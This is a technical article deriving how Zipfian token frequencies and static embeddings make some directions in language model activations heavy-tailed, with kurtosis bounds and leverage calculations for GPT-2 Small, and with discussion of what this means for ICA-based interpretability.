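# How token frequency produces heavy-tailed directions in language model activations

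## Kurtosis, directions and token frequency

A language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent. Some of their methods search the space of activations for directions along which the values are far from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), with most values close together and a few extreme. Researchers using these methods treat such heavy tails as a hint that the direction is meaningful, for instance that it responds to legal prose or to the inside of a quotation.

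Heavy tails can also arise simply because some tokens are far more common than others. A language model first maps each token to a fixed vector, regardless of the surrounding text. A vector that appears once in a hundred thousand positions may well be an outlier along some direction before the model has used any context. How much of a trained model's non-Gaussianity comes from this has to be measured.

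### From text to activations

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each appearance of a token in text is an occurrence. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) describes as repeatedly finding the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols in a corpus and merging it into a new symbol. Each merge adds one item to the vocabulary. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

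Inside the model a token first appears as a one-hot vector $t$, with one entry per vocabulary item, all of them 0 except for a single 1. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token and, in the smallest GPT-2, 768 columns. The multiplication simply picks out the token's row. That row, $e_i$ for token $i$, is the static embedding, and it is the same in every sentence. GPT-2 also adds a vector $p_n$ that depends only on the position $n$ in the text, a step that the blog post *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* places before the first layer. The starting activation is therefore

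$$x_0 = e_i + p_n .$$

After the embedding come the model's blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (MLP). Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how they connect: every layer takes a linear projection of a running total as its input and adds its output back to that total. The running total is the residual stream. After $L$ layers it holds

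$$x_L = e_i + p_n + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L ,$$

where $u_1$ to $u_L$ are the layers' contributions. The static embedding thus stays in the sum at every depth. Later layers can cancel it or swamp it, but nothing in the architecture forces them to, so an effect that begins in the embedding matrix can still be present deep inside the model.

### Projection and excess kurtosis

A direction is a vector $v$ with as many entries as the activation $x$. Projecting $x$ onto $v$ means taking the dot product $z = \langle v, x\rangle$, which gives one number per occurrence. These methods examine the shape of the histogram of $z$ over many occurrences.

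Excess kurtosis summarises one aspect of that shape. It is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)^2\right)^2} - 3 .$$

Subtracting 3 puts a Gaussian at zero. Because of the fourth power, values far from the mean dominate the numerator.

The ten numbers −2, −2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 and 8 have a mean of 0. Their squares add up to 76, so the variance is 7.6. Their fourth powers add up to 4,132, of which 4,096 comes from the 8, so the fourth moment is 413.2. The excess kurtosis is 413.2 / 7.6² − 3, or about 4.2. Without the 8, the excess kurtosis of the remaining nine numbers is about −1.1.

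Replacing the 8 in the example with an 80 raises the excess kurtosis only to 5.1, because the larger outlier also increases the variance in the denominator. Keeping the 8 but using eleven copies of the nine ordinary numbers, so that the 8 is one value in a hundred, raises the excess kurtosis to about 32. Once an outlier is clearly separate from the rest, its rarity affects excess kurtosis far more than its size does, which makes token frequency an obvious candidate for the cause of heavy-tailed directions.

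### Why researchers look for non-Gaussian directions

The argument for using kurtosis starts from the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent effects tends towards a Gaussian. If $n$ independent signals have equal variance and each has excess kurtosis $k$, their sum has excess kurtosis $k/n$. A hundred such signals, each strongly heavy-tailed with $k = 50$, have a sum with excess kurtosis 0.5, which is hard to tell from a Gaussian by eye. The projection onto a random direction in activation space is usually a sum of many signals like this, whereas the projection onto a direction aligned with one selective signal stays near a baseline most of the time and jumps when the signal is present. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) presents the intuition that interpretable directions are often selective, and that selective directions should look less Gaussian than random ones.

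Selectivity tends to produce high kurtosis, but the reverse inference is weaker because high kurtosis does not show what a direction is selective for. A direction that fires only on the word "zebra" is highly selective, but a researcher could get the same information from the tokenizer.

Three techniques come up repeatedly in this work. One is whitening, a preparatory step that *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) breaks down into centring, decorrelation and standardization. Centring subtracts the mean, decorrelation rotates the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and standardization divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has variance 1, so directions differ only in the shape of their distributions.

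Independent component analysis (ICA) whitens the data and then searches for the rotation whose coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. Liu and Han use an algorithm that optimises the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine instead of maximising kurtosis. This function grows roughly linearly for large values, so extreme outliers influence it less than they would a fourth power. They then report kurtosis separately.

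Another method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has entries, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Its training objective does not include kurtosis, but a direction that is active on few occurrences tends to have high kurtosis.

### Zipf's law in a vocabulary of 50,257

In nearly every language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank. This is Zipf's law. To turn it into probabilities for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, divide by the sum of all the terms:

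$$p_r = \frac{1}{r\,H_V}, \qquad H_V = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1V .$$

For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the harmonic sum $H_V$ is about 11.4, which gives these idealised values:

| Rank | Share of occurrences | Expected count in a million occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 87,700 |
| 10 | 0.88% | 8,770 |
| 100 | 0.09% | 877 |
| 1,000 | 0.009% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009% | 9 |
| 50,257 | 0.0002% | 2 |

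The top 168 tokens, a third of one percent of the vocabulary, make up half of the text, while the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up about 6%. Analyses of this kind commonly use a sample of a million occurrences, but the last rows of the table show that a sample of that size contains only a handful of examples of any one rare token. A kurtosis that depends on such a token is therefore based on very few data points.

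Real word counts only approximate Zipf's law. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, calls word frequencies "near-Zipfian" because a simple curve fits most of the variation, but the remaining errors follow a pattern, even among the 25 most frequent words. Many of GPT-2's tokens are also fragments of words, which could weaken the fit. Berman and Stapleton tested this by running byte-pair encoding on a collection of film reviews. Counts of single characters fit the law poorly, but the fit improved as merges accumulated. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) compared vocabularies of ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million items, and found that the curve bends once the vocabulary is large enough to include whole phrases. GPT-2's vocabulary is much smaller than that.

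The idealised numbers are close to measured ones for the bulk of the text. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 500 most frequent words cover about 59% of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and that the top 2,500 cover 75.5%. The formula above gives 59.6% and 73.7%. The agreement is partly luck, because Kim counted words and the formula is for tokens, but it suggests that the skew is of the right order of magnitude.

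Zipf's formula is less reliable at the very top of the ranking. Yokoi and colleagues put "the" at 5.89% of English text, well under the 8.8% that the formula predicts. Berman and Stapleton write that the most common words occur more often than the ideal curve predicts, whereas *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports that they occur less often. They may disagree because they mean different curves. Mandelbrot's modification of the law, which Piantadosi adopts, replaces the rank $r$ by $r + 2.7$. With 50,257 items, it predicts a top share of 2.8%, so the observed share of "the" falls between the two predictions. By rank 100 the two formulas differ little (0.09% against 0.10%), and the many infrequent tokens matter most for heavy tails.

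### Counting occurrences or counting vocabulary items

Any statistic of embeddings, whether a mean, a variance or a kurtosis, depends on how much weight each token gets. Write $a_i = \langle v, e_i\rangle$ for the projection of token $i$'s embedding and $w_i$ for its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-\bar a)^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-\bar a)^2\right)^2} - 3, \qquad \bar a = \sum_i w_i a_i .$$

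Occurrence weighting sets $w_i$ to $p_i$, the token's share of running text. Vocabulary weighting sets every $w_i$ to $1/V$, as happens when someone computes a statistic over the rows of the embedding matrix.

If each word is one token, the text "the cat saw the dog" has five token occurrences but only four distinct tokens. Suppose "dog" projects to 1 along some direction and the other three words project to 0. Vocabulary weighting uses the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and gives an excess kurtosis of −0.67. Occurrence weighting counts "the" twice, so it uses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and gives +0.25. The embeddings and the direction are the same in both calculations, but the first result is below the Gaussian value of 0 and the second is above it.

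The gap is much wider on a real vocabulary. Yokoi and colleagues sampled fifty words from the vocabulary and fifty from running text. The vocabulary sample included "scintillation", "rubato" and "monocyte", while the text sample included "the" several times, along with "of", "for" and "to". (They follow linguists in calling a vocabulary item a "type" and each occurrence a "token".) *TIDE* (2026) gives counts for the 128,256-item vocabulary of LLaMA-3, a family of models from Meta, on WikiText-103, a corpus of about 120 million occurrences. Only 65,569 of the items appear in the corpus. The rarest tenth of those appear once or twice each, so they make up at most about 0.01% of the text. Vocabulary weighting, which weights each of the 128,256 rows equally, would give them about 5% of the total.

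Some rows of an embedding matrix may belong to tokens that never appear in ordinary text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) counted GPT-2's tokens across nine billion token occurrences in OpenWebText and found no occurrences of many glitch tokens, which are extremely rare tokens with poorly trained embeddings. Tokens with no occurrences are included in vocabulary-weighted kurtosis but not in occurrence-weighted kurtosis.

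The distinction matters when reading published results because a single study can use both weightings. Liu and Han fit ICA to the rows of the embedding matrix for the embedding layer, but to a million sampled text positions for the later layers. A difference between their results for the embedding layer and the first block therefore reflects both the model's computation and the change in weighting.

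For activations on real text, the relevant weighting is by occurrence. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds this weighting into its theory by treating each input embedding as an independent draw from the vocabulary, with Zipfian probabilities. Tokens in real language are not independent, but this doesn't affect the kurtosis of static embeddings, because the formula above depends only on the projections and the weights. Shuffling a corpus therefore leaves its embedding-layer kurtosis unchanged, provided position vectors are excluded.

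### The claim and its two readings

The claim under test is that token frequency makes directions in language model activations heavy-tailed. The weaker version is that skewed frequencies can do this without any contribution from context or what the model has learned about language. A derivation would establish this, as would a network with random weights whose activations had heavy tails on Zipfian input but not when all tokens were equally common.

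The stronger reading is that token frequency explains most of the excess kurtosis in trained models. Testing this requires measuring how much of the kurtosis in a trained model's activations follows from which token is at each position, and comparing that with what remains. A derivation alone can't settle it. The weaker reading could be true and the stronger one false if, for example, rare tokens had their own heavy-tailed directions but most of the directions that ICA finds in the middle layers responded to topic or syntax. If the stronger reading is true, directions with high kurtosis mostly encode the input token, so high kurtosis is poor evidence that the model has computed anything from context.

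## Theory: how a single token makes a direction heavy-tailed

Algebra alone can settle the weaker reading. The derivation needs only the token frequencies, the number of tokens and the number of dimensions. It assumes that all static embeddings have the same length and point in random directions. Its steps use standard results from statistics and linear algebra. The application of the bound to GPT-2 Small (the smallest GPT-2) and the resulting numbers are original calculations, not measurements of a trained model.

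### A token with a direction of its own

Consider a direction along which one token projects to 1 and every other token projects to 0. If the token makes up a share $p$ of running text, the projection is an on/off signal with mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Its fourth central moment is

$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)\,p^4 = p(1-p)\,[\,1-3p(1-p)\,].$$

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

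$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

This is the excess kurtosis of a Bernoulli variable, or on/off signal. When $p$ is small, it is close to $1/p$. The height of the signal doesn't affect the kurtosis, because replacing the 1 with a 50 multiplies the fourth moment and the squared variance by the same factor.

A token that made up half of all text would have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest value any distribution can have. Excess kurtosis reaches zero when the token's share falls to about 21%, and no token in ordinary English comes near that share. With idealised Zipfian frequencies for 50,257 tokens, the excess kurtosis is 6.5 at rank 1, 109 at rank 10, about 11,400 at rank 1,000 and about 573,000 at the last rank.

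Each of the 50,257 coordinates of a one-hot vector is an on/off signal for one token, so the input to a language model is extremely heavy-tailed before any weight has acted on it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) suggest that even a network with random weights may preserve the sparse structure of its inputs. How much of this structure remains after the embedding depends on how much the signals interfere when the model compresses 50,257 of them into 768 numbers.

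### Leverage

In 768 dimensions, most tokens cannot have a direction to themselves. Along any direction that picks out "zebra", thousands of other tokens will have projections that differ from zero. To measure how much they interfere, let $p_t$ be the share of token $t$ in running text and $e_t$ its embedding, and define the occurrence-weighted mean and covariance:

$$\mu = \sum_t p_t e_t, \qquad x_t = e_t - \mu, \qquad S = \sum_t p_t\, x_t x_t' .$$

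Here $x_t$ is the centred embedding and the prime marks a transpose. The variance along a direction $v$ is $v'Sv$. The token-aligned direction for token $t$ is

$$v_t = S^{-1}x_t .$$

Pointing straight at the token, along $x_t$, would be a worse choice, since other tokens may also vary a great deal in that direction. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ tilts the direction away from where the variance is already large. The leverage of the token is

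$$L_t = p_t\, x_t' S^{-1} x_t .$$

In regression analysis, leverage measures how far a data point lies from the others, relative to their spread. The version here also weights each token by its frequency.

Let $q_t = x_t'S^{-1}x_t$. Token $t$ projects to $q_t$ along its token-aligned direction $v_t$, and the total variance along that direction, $v_t'Sv_t$, is also $q_t$. The token contributes $p_t q_t^2$ of this variance, so its share is $p_t q_t$, which is its leverage $L_t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other direction gives the token a larger share.

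The leverages of all tokens add up to the number of dimensions $d$:

$$\sum_t L_t = \operatorname{tr}\Big(S^{-1}\sum_t p_t\,x_t x_t'\Big) = \operatorname{tr}(S^{-1}S) = d .$$

In GPT-2 Small, the leverages of the 50,257 tokens sum to 768, an average of 0.015. If one token's leverage is near 1, the average for the rest is lower.

### The bound on kurtosis

Along the token-aligned direction, token $t$ alone contributes $p_t q_t^4$ to the fourth moment. The other tokens can only add to it, because fourth powers are never negative. Dividing by the squared variance $q_t^2$ gives

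$$\kappa_t \;\ge\; p_t q_t^2 - 3 \;=\; \frac{L_t^2}{p_t} - 3 .$$

This inequality holds for any set of embeddings, random or trained, as long as $S$ has an inverse. Heavy tails require a rare token that also accounts for a good part of the variance along some direction.

When a token has a direction to itself, its leverage is $1-p_t$, and the bound is less than 0.01 below the exact on/off formula even for the most common token. The bound can be loose in crowded spaces. Suppose four tokens lie in a plane, each at distance 1 from the origin. Two are at opposite ends of the horizontal axis and each make up 10% of the text. The other two are at opposite ends of the vertical axis and each make up 40%. The variance is 0.2 horizontally and 0.8 vertically. Each token has a leverage of 0.5, so the leverages sum to 2, the dimension of the plane. The bound for a horizontal token is −0.5, but the actual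 excess kurtosis along the horizontal axis is 2, because the token at the opposite end contributes just as much. Along the vertical axis, the excess kurtosis is −1.75. The embeddings all have the same length and leverage, so the horizontal axis is heavy-tailed and the vertical axis light-tailed only because the tokens differ in frequency.

### Leverage in a Zipfian vocabulary

To get numbers for GPT-2 Small, leave out the mean for a moment and split the covariance into the part due to token $t$ and the part due to all the others, $S = S_{-t} + p_t x_t x_t'$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a single term of this kind. Inserting it into the definition of leverage gives

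$$L_t = \frac{p_t\, g_t}{1 + p_t\, g_t}, \qquad g_t = x_t' S_{-t}^{-1} x_t .$$

If the embedding of token $t$ points in a random direction that has nothing to do with the other tokens, $g_t$ is close to the same number $g$ for every token when there are many dimensions. Setting $b = 1/g$ turns the formula into

$$L_t \approx \frac{p_t}{p_t + b} .$$

The constant $b$ acts as a background variance, measured in units of squared embedding length. A token supplies most of the variance along its direction only when it is common enough for its own contribution, in the same units, to exceed $b$.

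Under Zipf's law, the token at rank $t$ has a share of $1/(tH_V)$, so the approximation becomes

$$L_t \approx \frac{c}{t+c}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{b\,H_V} .$$

The leverages must add up to $d$, which fixes $c$. The sum of $c/(t+c)$ over 50,257 ranks is about 764 for $c = 128$ and 769 for $c = 129$, so $c$ is about 129 when $d = 768$. The token at rank 129 therefore supplies half the variance along its token-aligned direction. The background $b$ is about 0.00068, roughly half the average variance per dimension, because the token-aligned direction has little overlap with the directions where common tokens supply most of the variance.

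Huang and colleagues analyse a closely related setup. They show that, for nearly orthogonal embeddings of length 1, the largest eigenvalues of the occurrence-weighted covariance matrix follow the probabilities of the most common tokens. The remaining eigenvalues behave like white noise, which has equal variance in every direction. Their division into signal and noise is similar to the comparison of $p_t$ with $b$, but they study variance rather than kurtosis, and a very common token can dominate an eigenvalue without making the direction very heavy-tailed.

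Putting the mean back multiplies the leverage by roughly $1-p_t$. This matters only for the few most common tokens, lowering the leverage at rank 1 from 0.99 to 0.91. The resulting values are:

| Rank | Excess kurtosis with a direction of its own | Approximate leverage | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Approximate lower bound on excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 0.91 | 3 | 6 |
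| 10 | 109 | 0.92 | 10 | 93 |
| 100 | 1,135 | 0.56 | 25 | 360 |
| 129 | 1,466 | 0.50 | 27 | 365 |
| 1,000 | 11,400 | 0.11 | 36 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 114,000 | 0.013 | 38 | 15 |
| 50,257 | 573,000 | 0.003 | 38 | 0.8 |

The distances are measured along each token's own direction, and bounds above 100 are rounded to the nearest 5. The bound is above 100 for tokens from about rank 11 to rank 1,570, which make up about 44% of the text. An excess kurtosis in the hundreds therefore doesn't require unusual tokens. A token at rank 129 appears about 680 times in a million token occurrences, often enough for a sample of that size to give a stable estimate.

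### Why the peak is in the middle

Other tokens contribute little to the variance along a common token's direction. As the token's frequency $p$ falls, its distance from the mean grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{p}$ standard deviations, and the excess kurtosis follows the on/off formula. The most common tokens aren't rare enough to produce a large value. The rank-1 token appears in one position out of eleven and lies only 3 standard deviations from the mean.

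For a rare token, the distance stops growing as its frequency falls. Other tokens supply nearly all the variance along its direction, so with embeddings of equal length it can lie at most about 38 standard deviations from the mean. Beyond that point, lowering the frequency only reduces the number of extreme values. The token's contribution to the kurtosis is about $p_t \times 38^4$, so halving its frequency halves the contribution.

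The earlier example with a single 8 among small numbers has the same turning point. Its excess kurtosis rises from 4.2 to about 32 as the 8 goes from one value in ten to one in a hundred, then falls to about 14.5 when the 8 is one value in a thousand. The 8 is still a clear outlier at that point, but it supplies only about an eighth of the variance.

In the Zipfian case, the two regimes meet at rank $c$. Ignoring the small correction for the mean, $L_t^2/p_t$ equals $H_V\,t\,c^2/(t+c)^2$. Its maximum is $H_V c/4$, at $t=c$. For GPT-2 Small, the maximum is about 368, or 365 after subtracting 3.

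### Finding the direction without knowing the token

The bound shows that heavy-tailed directions exist, but not that a method searching for non-Gaussian directions would find them. Work on mixtures of two groups helps answer that question. Here, one group is the occurrences of a single token and the other is the occurrences of all other tokens. The direction that best separates the groups is the linear discriminant, which is the inverse covariance within the groups multiplied by the difference between their means. It is the same as the token-aligned direction because $S$ differs from the covariance of the remaining tokens only by a scale factor and a term along that difference, and by the Sherman–Morrison formula neither changes the direction.

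*Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) studies searches that find this direction, the linear discriminant, without knowing which point belongs to which group. It builds on a 2001 result by Peña and Prieto for two Gaussian groups with the same covariance. Kurtosis is highest along the linear discriminant if the smaller group makes up less than about 21% of the data, and lowest there if the groups are more balanced. This threshold is the share at which the on/off formula crosses zero. Every token in a natural vocabulary has a share below it, so maximizing kurtosis is the right way to search for a token's direction.

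The theorem doesn't fit static embeddings exactly. It gives both groups the same spread, whereas all occurrences of one token have an identical embedding and hence no spread at all. Javed (2026), in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*, covers a family of distributions that includes this case. In these mixtures a random quantity $W$ both shifts a Gaussian vector and scales its variance. Setting $W$ to 0 when the token occurs and to 1 otherwise produces a fixed point against a Gaussian background. Let $u$ be the squared distance between the token and the mean of the others along some direction, in units of the others' variance. Javed's general formula then reduces to

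$$\kappa = \frac{p\,\big[(1-6p(1-p))\,u^2 - 6(1-2p)\,u + 3\big]}{(1-p)\,(1+pu)^2} .$$

As $u$ grows, this approaches $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$, the value for a token with its own direction. For a rare token, excess kurtosis increases with distance once the token is more than about 1.7 standard deviations away. The token-aligned direction maximises that distance, so it also maximises kurtosis for any token well outside the background. Javed reaches a matching conclusion for the wider family. Under suitable conditions, kurtosis is highest along the shift in the mean if the Gaussian part has equal variance in all directions; otherwise, the covariance modifies that direction.

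Finite samples need not be much of an obstacle. Radojičić and colleagues derive a formula for how precisely a kurtosis search recovers the discriminant, compared with a method that knows the groups. For the frequency of the token at rank 129 and the separation implied by the calculation above, the kurtosis search's sampling variance is only about 1% larger. This again assumes two Gaussian groups with equal covariance, which activations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens only loosely resemble.

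They also prove that such a two-group mixture fits the model behind ICA, because a suitable linear transformation gives one coordinate that separates the groups and others that are independent Gaussian noise. The model fits less well with many tokens. Each position holds exactly one token, so the on/off signals for different tokens exclude one another and are not fully independent. ICA also returns at most 768 components for GPT-2 Small, about half the number of tokens whose bound exceeds 100, so it can't return a separate component for each of these tokens. The calculation doesn't show which of them would get one.

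### The same vocabulary with equal frequencies

Not all of this kurtosis comes from the skew in token frequencies. Some would remain if every token were equally common, simply because each position holds one of a finite number of fixed vectors. With equal frequencies each token has a share of $1/V$ and an average leverage of $d/V$, so

$$\frac{L_t^2}{p_t} \approx \frac{d^2}{V} = \frac{768^2}{50{,}257} \approx 12 .$$

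Subtracting 3 gives a lower bound of about 9 on the excess kurtosis. But when all tokens are equally frequent, the projections of the other tokens are close to Gaussian and add almost 3 back, so the excess kurtosis is about 12 for every token. The Zipfian peak of 365 is about thirty times that.

Compared with equal frequencies, Zipfian frequencies raise the kurtosis along the directions of moderately common tokens and lower it for tokens beyond about rank 15,900, the rarest two thirds of the vocabulary. The token at rank 1 is too common for its kurtosis to rise.

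The equal-frequency value of 12 depends on each token having the same vector every time it appears. If every occurrence received a new random Gaussian vector, a million occurrences would act like a vocabulary of a million items. $d^2/V$ would then drop to about 0.6, and it would approach zero as the sample grew. Heap and colleagues use such input as a control for sparse autoencoders, replacing a model's token embeddings with new Gaussian noise at each occurrence.

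Vocabulary weighting corresponds to the equal-frequency case. Liu and Han use it for GPT-2's embedding layer and also scale every row to the same length before whitening, which matches two of the assumptions here, equal frequencies and equal norms. Random embeddings treated this way would have an excess kurtosis of only about 12 along their token-aligned directions, so a much higher value must come from how training arranged the embeddings. Token frequency could have influenced that arrangement, but it doesn't enter the statistic directly.

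The factor of thirty depends on GPT-2 Small's number of dimensions and vocabulary size. If the number of dimensions doubled to 1,536 with the same vocabulary, the Zipfian peak would rise to about 850 and move to rank 300. The equal-frequency value would quadruple to 47, so the peak would be about 18 times as large.

### How much the assumptions matter

**Isotropy.** The derivation took embeddings to point in random directions with no direction favoured. Trained embeddings are anisotropic, but some kinds of anisotropy have no effect on leverage. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes nothing, because the formula subtracts the mean. Stretching the whole cloud of embeddings along some directions also changes nothing. If an invertible matrix $A$ multiplies every embedding, the covariance becomes $ASA'$, and

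$$(Ax_t)'(ASA')^{-1}(Ax_t) = x_t'S^{-1}x_t .$$

Similar embeddings are a more serious problem. A vocabulary may contain "cat", "Cat" and "cats" as separate tokens with nearly the same vector. Suppose two tokens, each as common as the one at rank 129, had identical embeddings. Their combined leverage would be about 2/3, and the excess kurtosis along their shared direction would be about 325 instead of 365. With ten such tokens, the excess kurtosis would still be about 120. The direction would still be heavy-tailed, but it would correspond to a group of similar tokens instead of a single one. Embedding lengths that vary with frequency would also change the leverages, because a token's squared length multiplies its share $p_t$.

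**The frequency curve.** If token shares fall as $1/t^a$ instead of $1/t$, the same method gives a peak of about 280 at rank 89 for $a=0.9$, and about 515 at rank 172 for $a=1.1$. Huang and colleagues assume an exponent above 1, which by this calculation would give a higher peak than $1/t$ does. Mandelbrot's version of Zipf's law lowers the peak to about 310. It also raises the bound for the most common token from 6 to 29, because it gives that token a smaller share. Moderate errors in the frequency curve change the peak by tens of percent, but it stays in the hundreds in all of these cases.

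If tokens and positions are independent, GPT-2's position vectors add a second covariance matrix $P$ to $S$. This reduces every leverage, because some of the variance along each direction comes from position. The bound still holds with the reduced leverage, since adding independent zero-mean variation cannot lower a token's average fourth power. The total leverage falls by at most the number of dimensions the position vectors occupy. If they occupied 20 dimensions, the peak would drop only to about 350. If they had the same covariance as the embeddings, every leverage would halve and the peak would fall to about 90.

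**Large dimension.** The approximation $c/(t+c)$ treats $g_t$ as the same for all tokens. For random embeddings of equal length in 768 dimensions, $g_t$ varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about 2.3%. Near rank 129, this variation moves the bound by about 8 in either direction, far less than the uncertainty from the frequency curve.

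## Theory: embedding norms, anisotropy and ordinary directions

The bound on kurtosis applies to token-aligned directions, and a random direction in 768 dimensions is unlikely to be close to any of them. To supply half the variance along a direction, the token at rank 129 must lie about 27 standard deviations from the mean. Its position along a random direction is roughly a draw from a Gaussian, which is almost never that extreme. Ordinary directions can still be heavy-tailed, because embeddings may differ in length and rare tokens may share a displacement. Except for results credited to a named work, the figures below are original calculations that assume idealised Zipfian frequencies, not measurements of a trained model.

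### Mixtures of long and short vectors

Take one occurrence whose activation lies at distance $r$ from the mean, and project it onto a direction chosen uniformly at random. In $d$ dimensions the result is close to Gaussian, with variance $r^2/d$ and fourth moment $3r^4/d^2$. Pooling the projections over all occurrences and many random directions gives

$$\kappa = \frac{3\,E[r^4]}{E[r^2]^2} - 3 = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(r^2)}{E[r^2]^2},$$

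where $E$ is an average over occurrences. If all the distances are equal, the excess kurtosis is zero. Otherwise the pooled values form a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, in which short vectors crowd the centre and long ones fill the tails.

The effect is small unless the norms differ a lot. If half the occurrences have a squared norm of 1 and the other half have a squared norm of 2, the mean squared norm is 1.5, the variance is 0.25, and the excess kurtosis is 3 × 0.25 / 1.5², or 0.33. If instead 1% of occurrences have ten times the norm of the rest, their squared norm is 100 times as large. Setting the squared norm of the rest to 1, the mean is 1.99, the variance is about 97, and the excess kurtosis is about 73.5. That 1% of occurrences accounts for half of all the variance in the data.

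Ordinary training may not produce large differences in embedding norm by itself. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size and found that the standard deviation of its embedding values grew from 0.020 to 0.026. If every row grew by the same factor, the excess kurtosis would not change. If the embeddings behind half the occurrences kept their initial size and the others reached 0.026, the excess kurtosis would be about 0.2.

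Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data approximately follow the mixture formula. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The distribution of squared lengths, divided by the dimension, must converge as the dimension grows, and two independent draws from the data must be nearly orthogonal. Dümbgen and Zerial warn that a dataset isn't necessarily Gaussian just because several of its projections look normal. Activations can therefore look nearly Gaussian in a random projection and still have extreme kurtosis along a token-aligned direction.

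Row normalization divides every activation by its norm, which removes this source of kurtosis. Liu and Han adopted it because a few token positions with very large norms made their ICA fits unstable. On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, 2 of 12 layers passed their strictest convergence test without normalization, and 8 passed with it. They found that random projections stayed close to Gaussian after normalization in all three models they studied.

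However, kurtosis depends on distance from the mean, and vectors of equal length can lie at unequal distances from it. Suppose 99% of normalized activations have a cosine of 0.95 with some common direction, the other 1% have a cosine of 0, and the remaining components are random. The small group's squared distance from the mean is then about 19 times the large group's, and the pooled excess kurtosis is about 7, even though every vector has length 1. A common direction this strong is plausible, since *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) cites earlier findings that arbitrary word pairs in GPT-2 have cosines close to 1. Liu and Han's near-Gaussian random projections suggest that the effect remaining after normalization was small in their data.

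### One random direction at a time

Pooling over many random directions hides how much they differ. At the embedding layer, each token projects to a single value along a fixed direction, so the histogram for that direction consists of spikes. Half the text falls into 168 of them. More text gives a more precise estimate of each spike's height but doesn't smooth the histogram.

A useful measure here is the effective number of distinct tokens,

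$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}.$$

For $N$ equally common tokens it equals $N$. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two independent draws give the same token, which Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, calls the collision probability. Ecologists use the same inverse as a measure of species diversity, and for long texts the collision probability is proportional to Yule's K, an old measure of how repetitive a vocabulary is. Under Zipf's law,

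$$\sum_t p_t^2 \approx \frac{\pi^2/6}{H_V^2} = \frac{1.645}{11.4^2} \approx 0.0127,$$

so the effective number is only about 79, in a vocabulary of 50,257.

Repeated tokens break Dümbgen and Zerial's condition that two independent draws be nearly orthogonal. About one in 79 pairs of independent occurrences consists of the same token twice, so the two vectors are identical. With a fixed vocabulary, adding dimensions doesn't make such pairs rarer, so the shape of the histogram keeps varying from one random direction to the next.

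For $n$ independent Gaussian values, the standard error of excess kurtosis is approximately $\sqrt{24/n}$ when $n$ is large. Replacing $n$ with the effective number gives about 0.55, which is roughly the spread of excess kurtosis across random directions for equal-length random embeddings. With a million independent Gaussian vectors, the spread would be about 0.005. An excess kurtosis of 0.5 along one direction of the embedding layer is therefore unremarkable, though it would appear to be overwhelming evidence of non-Gaussianity in a test that treated the million occurrences as independent.

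Existing theorems on finite data are of little use at this size. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) bounds the difference between a projection and a Gaussian for a fixed number of vectors in a fixed dimension. The bound gets worse as the largest mean squared projection grows. For embeddings with a squared length of 768, the most common token in a Zipfian distribution alone raises that quantity to at least 67. The theorem then covers only discrepancies above 1.86, and no discrepancy can exceed 2. For a million distinct Gaussian vectors, the threshold would be about 0.23.

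The figure of 79 depends heavily on the top of the ranking, where Zipf's formula is least reliable. The most common token supplies 61% of the collision probability and the top ten supply 94%. Mandelbrot's version of the law gives the top token a smaller share, which raises the effective number to about 300.

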